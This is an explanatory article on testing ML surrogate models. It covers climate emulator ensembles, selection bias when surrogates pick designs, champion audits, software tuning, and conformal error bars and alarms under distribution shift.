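Running the surrogate inside the simulation also measures how much time it saves. The exact neutrino calculation takes 16.9% of the running time on the processor that limits the simulation's speed, so even a surrogate that took no time could speed up the simulation by only 1/(1 − 0.169), or about 1.2 times. One network was 5.8 times faster per call than the solver, but the whole simulation ran at about the same speed, at 0.296 seconds per step compared with 0.318.

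### Thousands of climate emulators

Five seeds were enough to separate the narrow and broad networks in the star, but smaller differences require many more. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks to replace the cloud calculations in a simplified climate model of a planet covered by ocean. They trained 330 networks for each of nine designs, a standard one and eight variations, and chose settings such as network size and learning rate at random. Each network then ran inside the climate model for a simulated year, or 17,520 half-hour steps, unless it crashed first.

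Among the roughly 1,300 networks that completed the simulated year, the Spearman correlation between the offline error in heating and the simulation's temperature error was 0.55. For the offline error in moistening, it was 0.53. Both quantities are errors, so a useful offline score gives a positive correlation.

The table shows some of the designs. Dropout means randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and memory means giving the network its previous outputs as inputs.

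| Design | Runs that completed the year | Offline heating error (K/day) | Median temperature error in the simulation (K) | Correlation of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43% | 1.93 | 3.48 | 0.86 |
| Train on absolute instead of squared errors | 75% | 1.91 | 4.64 | 0.71 |
| No dropout | 29% | 1.85 | 2.51 | 0.35 |
| No memory | 10% | 2.50 | 4.28 | 0.31 |
| Train on three climates | 70% | 1.93 | 3.24 | 0.86 |

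Two changes reduced the offline error but had opposite effects in the simulation. Training on absolute errors made crashes rarer but the surviving runs less accurate, and removing dropout did the reverse. Training on three climates (one colder and one warmer than the standard) improved both survival and accuracy but made no detectable difference to the offline error, so someone choosing a design by that error would have had no reason to prefer it.

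The simulation errors exclude crashed runs, which could make a design look better than it is if its worst networks crash. Lin and colleagues checked for this by comparing median errors over time, including each run until it crashed, and found no sign that the exclusion had affected their conclusions.

They then estimated how many networks per design are needed to detect a real difference 80% of the time. Removing dropout, which changed the median error by almost 1 K, required 29. Training on three climates changed it by 0.24 K and required 312, and leaving ozone out of the inputs changed it by 0.21 K and required 384. These numbers are high partly because more than half of the standard networks crash and contribute no final error. The estimates are rough, but they imply that comparing design changes of this size can take about a hundred runs per design, and sometimes several hundred.

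A single good run can be misleading. Of all 2,970 networks, the one with the smallest average temperature biases used specific instead of relative humidity as an input, but only 17% of the networks with that design completed the year.

### The Kaggle competition

In 2024, a competition on the data-science website Kaggle offered $50,000 in prizes for emulating a more realistic climate model, with continents and seasons. About 700 teams took part. The organisers scored the entries by offline R², so an entry could win without running inside a simulation.

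Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then ran networks based on the winning entries inside the climate model. They used one architecture from each of the five top teams, plus the type of network that Hu and colleagues had used. They trained five versions of each, with three seeds per version, and ran the resulting 90 networks for up to five simulated years. All used the rule that splits clouds into liquid and ice by temperature.

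Crashes were much less of a problem than in the earlier work. With the standard inputs, five of the six architectures ran for five years without drifting, regardless of the seed. Very different architectures can now be stable, at least at this model's coarse resolution of 384 columns for the whole globe.

The offline scores were still a poor guide to the rest. The winners' lead over the older network nearly vanished once every architecture had the same inputs and training settings, although the first-place architecture still had the highest R². Extra inputs, such as the rates of heating and moistening at earlier steps, then raised the offline R² of every architecture. Inside the climate model, however, they had very different effects:

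- The first-place architecture crashed within ten simulated days.
- The third-place architecture completed only one run out of three.
- The fourth-place architecture had drifted badly with the standard inputs, but now had the lowest temperature error of the group.

Seeds had almost no effect on the offline R², but in several groups one seed crashed or drifted while the others ran normally. With only three seeds per group, the comparisons between architectures are tentative.

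Nearly all the networks shared some errors. Offline, they predicted too much moisture near the surface in the tropics and too little higher up. In the simulation, they all produced too little water vapour in the tropics. This resembles the consistent bias in the star simulation, and a different architecture or a favourable random seed is unlikely to remove it. Lin and colleagues suggest penalising such biases directly during training.

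The competition did lead to progress. The best of the 90 simulations had a temperature error 11% below the previous record, and there were also new records for humidity, clouds and wind. No single network beat the earlier results on every variable.

### Why offline error predicted one result and not the other

In the climate ensembles, offline error had a correlation of about 0.55 with error in use. In the star simulation, its correlation with how long a network survived was near zero. The climate correlation leaves out every run that crashed, so it describes accuracy only among networks that survived. Offline error could easily predict accuracy but not survival. The climate results suggest this, since of two changes that lowered offline error, one raised the survival rate and the other lowered it.

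The climate networks also differed from each other far more than the star-simulation networks did. Their settings varied at random, and dropout in particular raised both the offline error and the error in the simulation, which created a correlation between the two. Without dropout, the correlation for temperature fell from 0.86 to 0.35, and for humidity it was no longer statistically detectable. In the star simulation, most networks within a family differed only in their random seed, so there was little variation in quality for an offline score to measure.

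Pooling also affected the two studies differently. In the star simulation, the pooled correlation of +0.73 came entirely from the difference between two families. In the climate study, the pooled correlation for temperature was 0.55, but it was at least 0.7 within seven of the nine designs. It was only 0.31 in the design without memory and 0.35 in the one without dropout.

The small sample is another reason for caution. With fourteen networks, a correlation of −0.04 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.5. A useful score would give a negative correlation in that study, so the data barely rule out a link as strong as the one in the climate ensembles.

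The states that the surrogates visited probably matter too. Offline error, measured on true states, is a poor guide to a network that soon reaches states 73 times farther from the data than real states are from each other. Climate runs that complete a year have presumably stayed closer to the conditions in their training data, although Lin and colleagues did not measure this distance for their 2,970 networks.

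In the climate ensembles, larger offline differences were also better predictors of performance in the simulation. Removing memory raised the offline error by 29%, and those networks did worse in every respect. Removing dropout changed the error by only 4% and training on absolute errors by only 1%, and neither change had a predictable effect on both survival and accuracy. An offline test can therefore rule out a clearly worse network among several trained on the same data, but choosing between close competitors requires running each in the simulation with several seeds.

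## What goes wrong when the surrogate is used to choose designs?

A design search uses a surrogate to score many candidates, then builds or simulates the one with the highest score. Every input is correct, and errors don't build up from step to step as they did in the star simulation. But the highest-scoring candidate is not typical. It came first because it is good, because the surrogate greatly overestimated it, or, most often, for both reasons.

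### How much selection inflates the prediction

Suppose a laboratory uses a surrogate to score 100 candidates that all have a true value of 50. The surrogate's errors are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The prediction for a randomly picked candidate is right on average. But the candidate with the highest score is the one with the largest error, which averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the laboratory expects about 60 and measures 50. With 1,000 candidates, the largest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations, and the laboratory expects about 63.

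Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ma and Zhao call it the selection tax and bound it from both sides. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the champion of $N$ candidates is over-predicted on average by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)}.$$

The bound holds even when the errors are correlated, because the champion's error cannot exceed the largest error in the pool. For equally good candidates with independent Gaussian errors, the average over-prediction is at least $(1-1/e)\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, where $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ is the level that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $1/N$. The table compares both bounds with the exact value for equally good candidates, in units of $\sigma$.

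| Candidates | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.54 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 2.51 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 2.35 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The surrogate overestimates its top-ranked candidate by less when the candidates' true values differ. Suppose the true values are also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 12, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 4. The predictions then have a variance of 144 + 16 = 160, and a tenth of that variance is error. The top-ranked of 100 candidates is predicted to beat the average by about 32, and on average a tenth of that lead, or 3.2, is error. This surrogate has an R² of 0.89.

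Cautious predictions can eliminate the bias. If candidates with a prediction of 60 have an average true value of 60, and the same holds for every other predicted value, then the prediction for the candidate that looks best is also right on average. Random forests tend to make cautious predictions, as in the climate models, while a linear model can extrapolate far beyond its training outputs.

### Good scores with bad choices

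Errors need not be Gaussian, and a few very large ones can do more harm than many small ones. Suppose a surrogate badly over-predicts 1% of candidates. A random pool of 100 contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the inflated predictions top the ranking, 63% of searches end with a badly over-predicted candidate, although a check of random candidates would find such errors in only 1% of them. Ma and Zhao prove that if a surrogate over-predicts a fraction $p$ of candidates, the one it ranks highest in a pool of $N$ is over-predicted with probability at most $1-(1-p)^N$, and that some surrogates reach this limit.

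They also construct examples in which a surrogate that scores better on the usual accuracy measures chooses worse designs. They measure how bad a choice is by its regret, which is the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the candidate the surrogate picked.

A surrogate can have a high R² and still choose one of the worst designs. In one example, half of 1,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half 0. The surrogate predicts every value exactly except for one candidate with a true value of 0, for which it predicts 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, but it chooses that candidate, so the regret is as large as possible. A surrogate with a very low R² can also choose the best design. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, its R² is −161, but it chooses the better candidate.

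Two surrogates with the same mean squared error can also lead to different choices. Suppose higher values are better, and one of 100 candidates has a true value of 10 while the rest have 0. A surrogate that predicts 1 too high for every candidate has a mean squared error of 1 and still ranks the best candidate first. A surrogate that predicts 0 for every candidate also has a mean squared error of 1, but it can't distinguish the best candidate from the others.

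- Surrogate A is off by 2 on every candidate. It predicts at least 8 for the best one and at most 2 for the others, so it chooses correctly.
- Surrogate B is exactly right on 99 candidates, but predicts 20 for one whose true value is 0. It chooses that one, and the regret is 10.

Both have a mean squared error of 4, but only B has a large positive error at the top of its ranking.

The choice of design depends on the order of the surrogate's predictions. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate's regret stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on every possible pool if and only if it never misorders two candidates whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If it misordered such a pair, its regret would exceed $\varepsilon$ on a pool containing only those two. Checking this condition pair by pair is impractical, because settling one doubtful comparison takes about as much work as running the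 true system on both candidates.

### The champion audit

Ma and Zhao instead propose rehearsing the search many times and checking what it picks. The audit starts from a trained surrogate, a source of candidates and the pool size $N$ that the search will use. It then goes as follows:

1. Choose how much over-prediction is tolerable, and how often the search may exceed it.
2. Draw a new pool of $N$ candidates and score them all with the surrogate.
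3. Run the true system on the champion only.
4. Count a failure if the prediction exceeds the true value by more than the tolerance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new pools until the failure rate is known precisely enough.

Scoring takes almost no computing time, so each round requires just one run of the true system. If 300 rounds produce no failures, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a surrogate that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300.

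Checking random candidates takes far more runs to give the same guarantee. It measures how often the surrogate over-predicts, but not whether the over-predicted candidates rank first in their pools, so the laboratory has to assume that they always do. With pools of 100, a failure rate of 1% then requires the surrogate to over-predict at most about one random candidate in 10,000. Establishing that takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, a hundred times as many as the champion audit.

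The hundredfold saving applies only to over-prediction. A surrogate can predict its champion's value correctly and still rank a much better candidate last, and the audit above cannot detect this. To bound the regret, Ma and Zhao run the true system on each champion and on one newly drawn candidate. They measure how often the new candidate is better by more than $\varepsilon$, then multiply that rate by $N$ to get an upper limit on the probability that the search misses a candidate that much better.

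Because of the factor of $N$, this guarantee requires many runs of the true system. For pools of 100 and a 10% chance of excessive regret, it takes 5,990 runs at 95% confidence, even if no new candidate ever beats a champion. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can do much better. In their proof, the surrogate gives the same low score to half of all candidates, and a small group of excellent ones may be hidden anywhere among them. The scores don't show where that group is, so every audit has to search without guidance.

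### Three tasks with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on tasks in which they knew the true value of every candidate. They used 1,152 settings of a gradient boosting model on a diabetes dataset, 576 settings of a support-vector classifier on a breast-cancer dataset, and the 15,625 neural networks in NAS-Bench-201, a public table of trained accuracies. Together these make 17,353 real training results.

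Ma and Zhao fitted 432 surrogates of six types, with different training sizes and random seeds. They trained half of the surrogates on randomly chosen candidates and the other half only on candidates from the worse half of the pool, like the data of a laboratory that has not yet found a good design. They then measured the regret when each surrogate was used to choose from pools of 100.

The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each of three measures and that regret across surrogates. The champion comparison is the audit with one new candidate per round. The pair comparison counts how often the surrogate puts two random candidates in the wrong order when they differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

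| Task | Training data | Champion comparison | Pair comparison | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting settings | random | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| | worse half | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector settings | random | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| | worse half | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Neural networks | random | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| | worse half | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

R² was a fair guide for the gradient boosting settings but a poor one for the neural networks, and R² alone does not show which case applies.

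The audit's near-perfect correlations are less surprising than they look because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, the champion comparison almost directly measures the search when it runs for thousands of rounds. When they limited the comparison to 120 rounds, or 240 runs of the true system, its correlations fell to between 0.80 and 0.94, still higher than those of R² in all six conditions.

The experiments also show why the audit has to be repeated for each trained surrogate. Ma and Zhao used the same recipe to fit ridge regression twice to the support-vector task. The two fits over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, so a random check could not distinguish them. In pools of 1,000, one fit never over-predicted its champion beyond the tolerance, and the other always did. On the gradient boosting task, with random training data, four of ten ridge fits failed more than 97% of the time,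 five failed less than 1% of the time, and one failed 13% of the time.

Random forests showed the opposite pattern. They and another method that averages nearby training outputs over-predicted up to a third of random candidates, yet their champions' failure rate fell to zero as the pools grew. The over-predictions were evidently not at the top of the ranking, where both methods predict conservatively. A check on random candidates would have rejected these safe surrogates.

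### What the audit saves, and where it is too strict

The savings are largest when any good design will do. For this case, Ma and Zhao modify the audit by recording the true values of 120 champions from pools of 100 and using the 12th lowest as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later champions will fall below that floor.

Among the neural networks, about a quarter of the champions were in the top 1% of all architectures. Testing only champions therefore takes about four runs of the true system per top-1% design, compared with 100 for testing random candidates. The 25-fold saving that Ma and Zhao report leaves out the 200 runs that trained the surrogate and the 120 that audited it. With those included, the saving is 6-fold for a laboratory that wants 25 designs and 14-fold for one that wants 100, and the surrogate reduces the total number of runs once a laboratory wants about four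 designs. The saving would also be smaller compared with a search that learned from its own measurements instead of testing at random.

These savings depend on measuring the champion before accepting it. In another experiment, a surrogate trained on the worse half of the gradient boosting settings predicted 0.43 for its champion, whose true value was 0.34. Recording predictions as if they were measurements is even riskier. Suppose two designs have true values of 0 and 10, and the surrogate's predictions reverse them. If a program adds the same two predictions to its records in every round, its statistical confidence in the worse design will grow, and it can select that design without ever running the true system.

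However, the regret audit can reject good surrogates. It counts every new candidate that beats the champion, including those the surrogate would have chosen had they been in the pool. Even with a perfect surrogate and a tolerance of zero, a new candidate beats the best of 99 others with probability 1/100, and multiplying by 100 gives a limit of 1 on the failure rate, which guarantees nothing. On a simulated task with several nearly equal optima, the limit for a perfect surrogate was about 0.73, although its regret was zero. Ma and Zhao acknowledge this problem and suggest counting only the new candidates that the surrogate ranks below the champion, which requires no extra runs. On the benchmarks they examined, the limit was several times the true failure rate.

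### Which measurements help

When a surrogate's large errors are rare, the best way to repair it is to measure the designs with the highest predictions first. Ma and Zhao took a perfect surrogate on a simulated task with 12,000 candidates and inflated some of its predictions until it failed the audit. Correcting the highest predictions first restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 measurements, whereas correcting predictions at random had not restored it after 6,400.

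Measuring random candidates worked better when the surrogate was trained from scratch. On a harder simulated task, a surrogate trained this way could meet the 10% regret guarantee with 600 measurements, while one that always measured its own highest predictions needed 1,800. The second surrogate learned mostly about one promising region, so it could not rule out better designs elsewhere. The repair experiment favoured the opposite strategy because its surrogate had already learned about every region.

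### Accuracy and results in software tuning

Many programs, such as databases and compilers, have dozens of options that affect their speed, and testing one combination can take hours. Tuning tools therefore often use a surrogate to predict performance from the options. In *Accuracy Can Lie*, Chen, Gong and Chen (2025) tested whether more accurate surrogates lead to better settings. They combined 10 types of model with 17 tuning tools on 29 programs, which gave 13,612 cases. They measured each surrogate's accuracy on randomly chosen settings that it had not trained on.

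Depending on the experimental setting, higher accuracy did not improve the result in up to 58% of cases and made it worse in up to 24%. The most accurate model gave the best result, or the least accurate model the worst, in only 14% to 45% of cases. Correlations between accuracy and result quality were mostly negligible and sometimes negative.

The benefit of a surrogate depended on how the tool used it. Batch tools train the surrogate once, search its predictions, and return the setting with the best predicted performance. Sequential tools update the surrogate after each measurement and return the best setting they measured. Sequential tools beat tools without a surrogate in up to 72% of cases, while batch tools gained little and sometimes did worse.

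Selection probably explains part of this difference. For smaller programs, the batch search scored every possible setting. For one database, that meant choosing the best of about 262,000 predictions from a surrogate trained on 90 measurements. When a sequential tool measures a promising setting and the result is disappointing, the next update lowers that setting's score, as in the droplet searches with an updated surrogate.

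Chen and colleagues attribute the weak link between accuracy and results to the shape of the landscape, meaning how performance changes from one setting to its neighbours. A surrogate can have a small average error and still misplace the few narrow regions where the good settings are. For sequential tools, the weak correlations may also have a simpler cause: these tools concentrate their measurements on promising settings, so their surrogates can improve there while remaining poor on the random settings used to measure accuracy.

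Large enough gains in accuracy still mattered. For surrogates with a percentage error between 30 and 40, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy had to improve by at least 13.3% before tuned performance improved considerably. More accurate surrogates needed smaller gains.

### Leaving out one search algorithm

Some surrogates are used to compare search algorithms rather than to find a design. Zela and colleagues built theirs so that researchers could test a new architecture-search algorithm in seconds instead of using 115 days of GPU time for a single run. A new algorithm may choose different architectures from those that earlier algorithms chose for the training data.

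The leave-one-optimizer-out test imitates this situation. It works like a held-out-configuration test, but it keeps every architecture that one search algorithm found out of the training set. Zela and colleagues used architectures from random search and a range of search algorithms. They compared the results with those from an ordinary test set that contained the same mix of algorithms as the training set.

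The table shows R² and a version of Kendall's tau that ignores accuracy differences below 0.1%, both for their gradient boosting surrogate.

| Algorithm left out | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test set) | 0.892 | 0.816 |
| Regularized evolution | 0.917 | 0.834 |
| BANANAS | 0.909 | 0.592 |
| GDAS | 0.429 | 0.595 |
| DARTS | −0.093 | 0.780 |

Leaving regularized evolution out of the training data made no difference, presumably because other algorithms had found similar architectures. DARTS often chooses networks with many skip connections, which pass data on unchanged. The training data contained few such networks, and the surrogate predicted accuracies that were too high but still ranked the networks well. With BANANAS, R² was high but the ranking was much worse, because this algorithm finds mostly good architectures that differ little from each other. The BANANAS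 result matters more for choosing a design, even though R² was lower for DARTS, because it shows that the surrogate ranks the best candidates poorly.

Zela and colleagues then ran each search algorithm on surrogates trained without that algorithm's data. Each search progressed similarly to the real one, although they had the resources for only one real run of each algorithm for comparison. Surrogates trained only on random architectures also produced realistic searches.

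The selection effect was visible but small. For a second set of architectures, Zela and colleagues trained the successive best designs from one search. The surrogate ranked them well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.895, but was slightly too optimistic about some of the last ones, where selection was strongest.

These surrogates were trained on tens of thousands of architectures, compared with 100 to 400 for those that Ma and Zhao tested on neural networks. They also had an easier task, because a surrogate can compare search algorithms correctly even if it slightly over-predicts all of their winners.

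Eggensperger, Lindauer and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates*, had already checked whether such comparisons still hold when one algorithm's data are missing. They trained surrogates for 11 tuning problems and compared the tuning algorithms with each other on both the surrogate and the real problem. They scored each pair of algorithms 0 if the two comparisons had the same result, 1 if the results were opposite, and 0.5 if only one comparison showed a significant difference. They then averaged these scores over pairs and over time.

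When the surrogate was trained on all the data, its error was at most 0.18 on any problem. Without data from the algorithm under test, the error changed little on most problems, but rose from 0.08 to 0.25 on one and from 0.17 to 0.47 on another. In the latter case, the surrogate showed no advantage for the SMAC algorithm over random sampling, although SMAC was substantially better on the real problem.

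Eggensperger and colleagues regard any error below 0.5 as showing broadly similar behaviour. This standard is generous, because a surrogate on which all algorithms always tied would have an error of at most 0.5. For a solver called ProbSAT, their surrogate trained on all the data was relatively inaccurate but reproduced every comparison between algorithms, because only a few options mattered and every algorithm found them.

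Zela and colleagues recommend publishing two versions of such a surrogate. The one trained on all the data predicts more accurately, and the one trained only on random architectures cannot favour algorithms that resemble those used to collect the data.

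## Can error bars and alarms replace a deployment-like test?

Replaying laboratory campaigns, auditing champions and running a surrogate inside its simulation all take work, and some require many new runs of the true system. Error bars and alarms seem to take less work. An error bar gives a range that should contain the true value, and an alarm sends unfamiliar inputs to the true system. But someone has to choose the error bar's width and the alarm's threshold from recorded data, and that choice can go wrong in the same way as a test split.

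### How split conformal prediction works

Split conformal prediction adds error bars to any surrogate. For intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time, the steps are:

1. Set some rows aside for calibration and train the surrogate on the others.
2. Predict each calibration row and record the residual, which is the absolute difference between prediction and true value.
3. Sort the $n$ residuals from smallest to largest and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
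4. For each new row, report the prediction plus or minus $q$.

With 19 calibration rows, $q$ is the 18th smallest residual. If $q$ is 9 µm and the surrogate predicts a droplet of 100 µm, the interval runs from 91 to 109 µm.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the proof, which only involves counting. If the new row and the 19 others are exchangeable, the new row's residual is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The interval contains the true value whenever the new residual is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

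The guarantee holds for any surrogate, however poor, because larger residuals produce wider intervals. But it requires calibration rows and future rows to be exchangeable. Shuffling a table makes its calibration and test rows exchangeable, so the intervals will pass a test on a random row split almost automatically. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, explain why the guarantee can fail for a new group. Pupils from one classroom resemble each other, so a pupil from a new classroom isn't exchangeable with them.

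The random-intercept example shows how much coverage can drop. Suppose the offsets and the noise are Gaussian. Calibration rows from known configurations have an error variance of 1.06, so the 90% interval is the prediction ± 1.69. On a new configuration the error variance is 5, and the same interval contains the true value only 55% of the time. The interval would have to be ± 3.68 to reach 90% coverage.

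### Coverage outside the table

Zhang found almost the same drop in the droplet data, although the close match is a coincidence. Zhang used conformalized quantile regression, a variant in which the interval width depends on the input. Intervals built for 90% coverage and calibrated on random rows covered 91.03% of the test rows from the original table but only 55.10% of the rows from other publications. The average width grew from 29 µm to 37 µm on the rows from other publications, but the errors grew faster.

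Error bars can also become unreliable without getting much wider. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel under several ways of holding out data. The average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, while coverage ranged from 91.0% to 37.6% and was lowest when a whole data source was held out.

Other kinds of error bar have similar problems. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares twelve methods, each with a target coverage of 95%, on seven engineering datasets. It tests each method on a random split, on a mild shift that still overlaps the training data, and on a severe shift. On five datasets the severe shift meant extrapolating, for example to concrete older than any in the training set. On the other two it meant a new type of engine fault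 or a new season. The table shows five of the methods, with the interval width as a share of the range of the true values.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
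| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

Tree-based models failed because they predict a constant beyond the training range. On one dataset, Lawal and colleagues trained them on buildings with glazing ratios up to 25% and tested them on buildings at 40%. Conformalized quantile regression, which used trees here, predicted the heating load it had learned at 25%, on average 22.8 kWh/m² instead of 25.4. Its intervals were therefore in the wrong place, and calibration widened them by an amount suited to the buildings with less glazing. Coverage was 4%.

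A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the training data, but how much depends on its settings. On a ship turbine dataset, the default settings produced intervals that contained the true value for every row but were too wide to be useful, at twice the entire range of true values.

Sometimes the inputs look normal and only their relation to the output changes. Lawal and colleagues calibrated an air-quality sensor on data from before December and tested it through the winter. At most 1.6% of the winter rows were outside the earlier range on any input. Yet the Gaussian process's error bars covered only 69% to 74% of the rows in each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% of held-out rows from before December.

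### Calibrating on whole configurations

If the surrogate will meet new configurations, the calibration rows should come from configurations it did not train on. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines, where each engine supplies many rows and the surrogate predicts its remaining life. Split conformal intervals covered 96% of rows from new engines when whole engines were held out for calibration. Coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life, when the calibration rows were chosen at random and often came from engines in the training set.

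Lee and colleagues adapt the guarantee to such data. Each of the $K$ calibration configurations gets a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its rows. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an imaginary residual of infinity, which represents the new configuration. The half-width $q$ is the smallest value for which the residuals up to $q$ have a combined weight of at least 90%.

All the real residuals together weigh $K/(K+1)$, so $q$ is finite only if

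$$\frac{K}{K+1} \ge 0.9, \quad\text{that is,}\quad K \ge 9.$$

With eight calibration configurations, the real residuals carry only 88.9% of the weight, which is short of 90%, so a 90% interval is infinite. With nine, $q$ is the largest residual in any of them, so one bad row can set the interval's width. A 95% guarantee requires 19 configurations. Even thousands of rows per configuration do not lower these minimums, and the training set needs separate configurations. A laboratory with only the four devices in the invented droplet table could not get a 90% guarantee for a fifth.

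In practice, calibrating on whole groups gives wider intervals. In a second analysis of the droplet data, Zhang compared the two kinds of calibration on the external rows. Calibrating on random rows gave 52.1% coverage with an average width of 34 µm. Calibrating on whole device geometries gave 84.8% coverage with an average width of 90 µm, about the median diameter of the single droplets in the original table (86 µm). Coverage could still fall short of 90% because the external rows came from other publications as well as other devices. In another of Zhang's analyses, having only six calibration groups limited the guarantee to 85.7%, which is $K/(K+1)$ for $K = 6$.

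Even a valid guarantee is an average over possible new configurations. In the random-intercept example, intervals of ± 3.68 cover 90% of rows overall. They cover nearly every row of a configuration with an offset of 0, but only 37% of the rows if the offset is 4. About one configuration in twenty has an offset at least that large, and a laboratory's single new device could be one of them. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) proposes using the first few measurements of the new group as well, which brings the method closer to a sequential test.

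### Error bars and alarms for a fusion surrogate

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* adds error bars, alarms and recalibration to a surrogate that predicts the growth rate of plasma instabilities in a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion device). A physics code takes minutes to hours to calculate this rate. On a random split, 90% intervals of ± 0.016 covered 89.9% of cases. When the test plasmas had a more triangular cross-section than the training ones, coverage fell to 85.3%.

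Calibrating on simulations of the new shape restored coverage. With 10 simulations, average coverage was 91.5%, but the half-width was 0.055. With 30, average coverage was 90.3% and the half-width was 0.026. Using 100 reduced the width only slightly further. The minimum is again nine simulations, by the same counting argument. These are averages over random draws, but in the worst 5% of draws of 30 simulations, coverage was about 82% or less.

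The alarms need no simulations of the new shape. One measures how much five separately trained networks disagree, and the other measures how far an input is from the training data. Both thresholds were set on familiar cases only, with about 1% false alarms. The disagreement alarm flagged only 2% of the new-shape cases, but the intervals missed the true value in 92% of those. The distance alarm flagged 22%. Together they flagged 22.7%, and when those cases were sent to the physics code, the intervals covered the true value in 92.5% of the rest. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the coverage figures.

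A second surrogate, trained on simulations of essentially one plasma, failed badly on machines absent from its training data. Its intervals had a half-width of about 0.05 and covered 92.3% of held-out runs on the training plasma. For a plasma from JET, a tokamak in Britain, it predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while the physics code gave 1.81. The error was more than 30 times the half-width.

The disagreement alarm flagged JET and the two other unseen machines, and it flagged none of the three plasmas in the training data. Six cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The distance alarm, which had worked well on the first surrogate, flagged all six, including the three in the training data.

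The first surrogate also failed on unseen machines. It tended to rank the growth rates for SPARC, an American tokamak, in reverse order, with a Spearman correlation of −0.52 with the physics code. Its alarms rejected the plasmas from all five real machines tested. Rejecting them was correct, but a company designing a new machine would still have no usable surrogate until it trained one on suitable simulations.

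Error bars were more useful for new settings of a familiar plasma. The study screened 42 operating points against a maximum growth rate, accepting a point if its whole interval was below the limit and rejecting it if the whole interval was above. Points whose interval contained the limit went to the physics code. Depending on the limit, the intervals were enough to decide between 43% and 98% of the points, and none of the 289 decisions across all limits was wrong.

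### Alarms on rows that look familiar

An alarm based on inputs cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. Zhang kept the surfactant Triton X-100 out of training. All of its rows were within the training range of every input, so a range check rejected none, but the surrogate's 90% intervals covered only 44.8% of the rows.

A distance alarm can also sort rows by source instead of by reliability. Zhang's first distance alarm kept 26 of the 64 external droplet rows. It rejected every row from the publication with the lowest percentage error and kept every row from the one with the highest. It did better when error was measured in micrometres, averaging 4.9 µm on the rows it kept and 17.3 µm on those it rejected. But ranking rows by channel size separated good predictions from bad better than any of the input-based alarms that Zhang tested for comparison.

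A related method gives more weight to calibration rows that resemble the new input, and returns an infinite interval when there are too few such rows. On Zhang's external rows, every interval was infinite. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, an average of 85% were infinite under severe shift. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so counting these as successes gives Zhang's surrogate 100% coverage even though the intervals provide no information. Finite intervals can be unreliable too. On the concrete data, the method gave finite intervals for only 3% of the severely shifted rows, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

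### Checking a surrogate against itself

Surrogates of physical systems allow another kind of alarm. Moving the true system forward by 16 steps gives the same state as moving it forward by 8 steps twice. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks that can jump ahead by different numbers of steps, so they could compare one long jump with two half-length jumps. If the results differ greatly, at least one of them is wrong.

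If every jump has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the true system magnifies differences by at most $L$ over a half-length jump, the results of one long jump and two half-length jumps differ by at most $\varepsilon(2+L)$. The long jump contributes $\varepsilon$, the first half-jump's error grows to at most $L\varepsilon$ during the second, and the second adds its own $\varepsilon$. A large difference therefore reveals an error, but a small one does not prove accuracy, because a network that returns its input unchanged passes the check perfectly. Lakshmanan and Chopra saw networks learn to do this when they trained them only for self-consistency.

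They tested the check on a chemical reaction with moving fronts, a gas with shock waves, and a ball bouncing in a box. Combining these three systems with six jump lengths and three test sets (familiar, mildly shifted and strongly shifted) gave 54 cases. They scored the check in each case by ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a run with a large error (roughly the worst quarter) shows a larger difference than a run without one. The median score was 0.76, and 53 of the 54 scores were above the chance level of 0.5.

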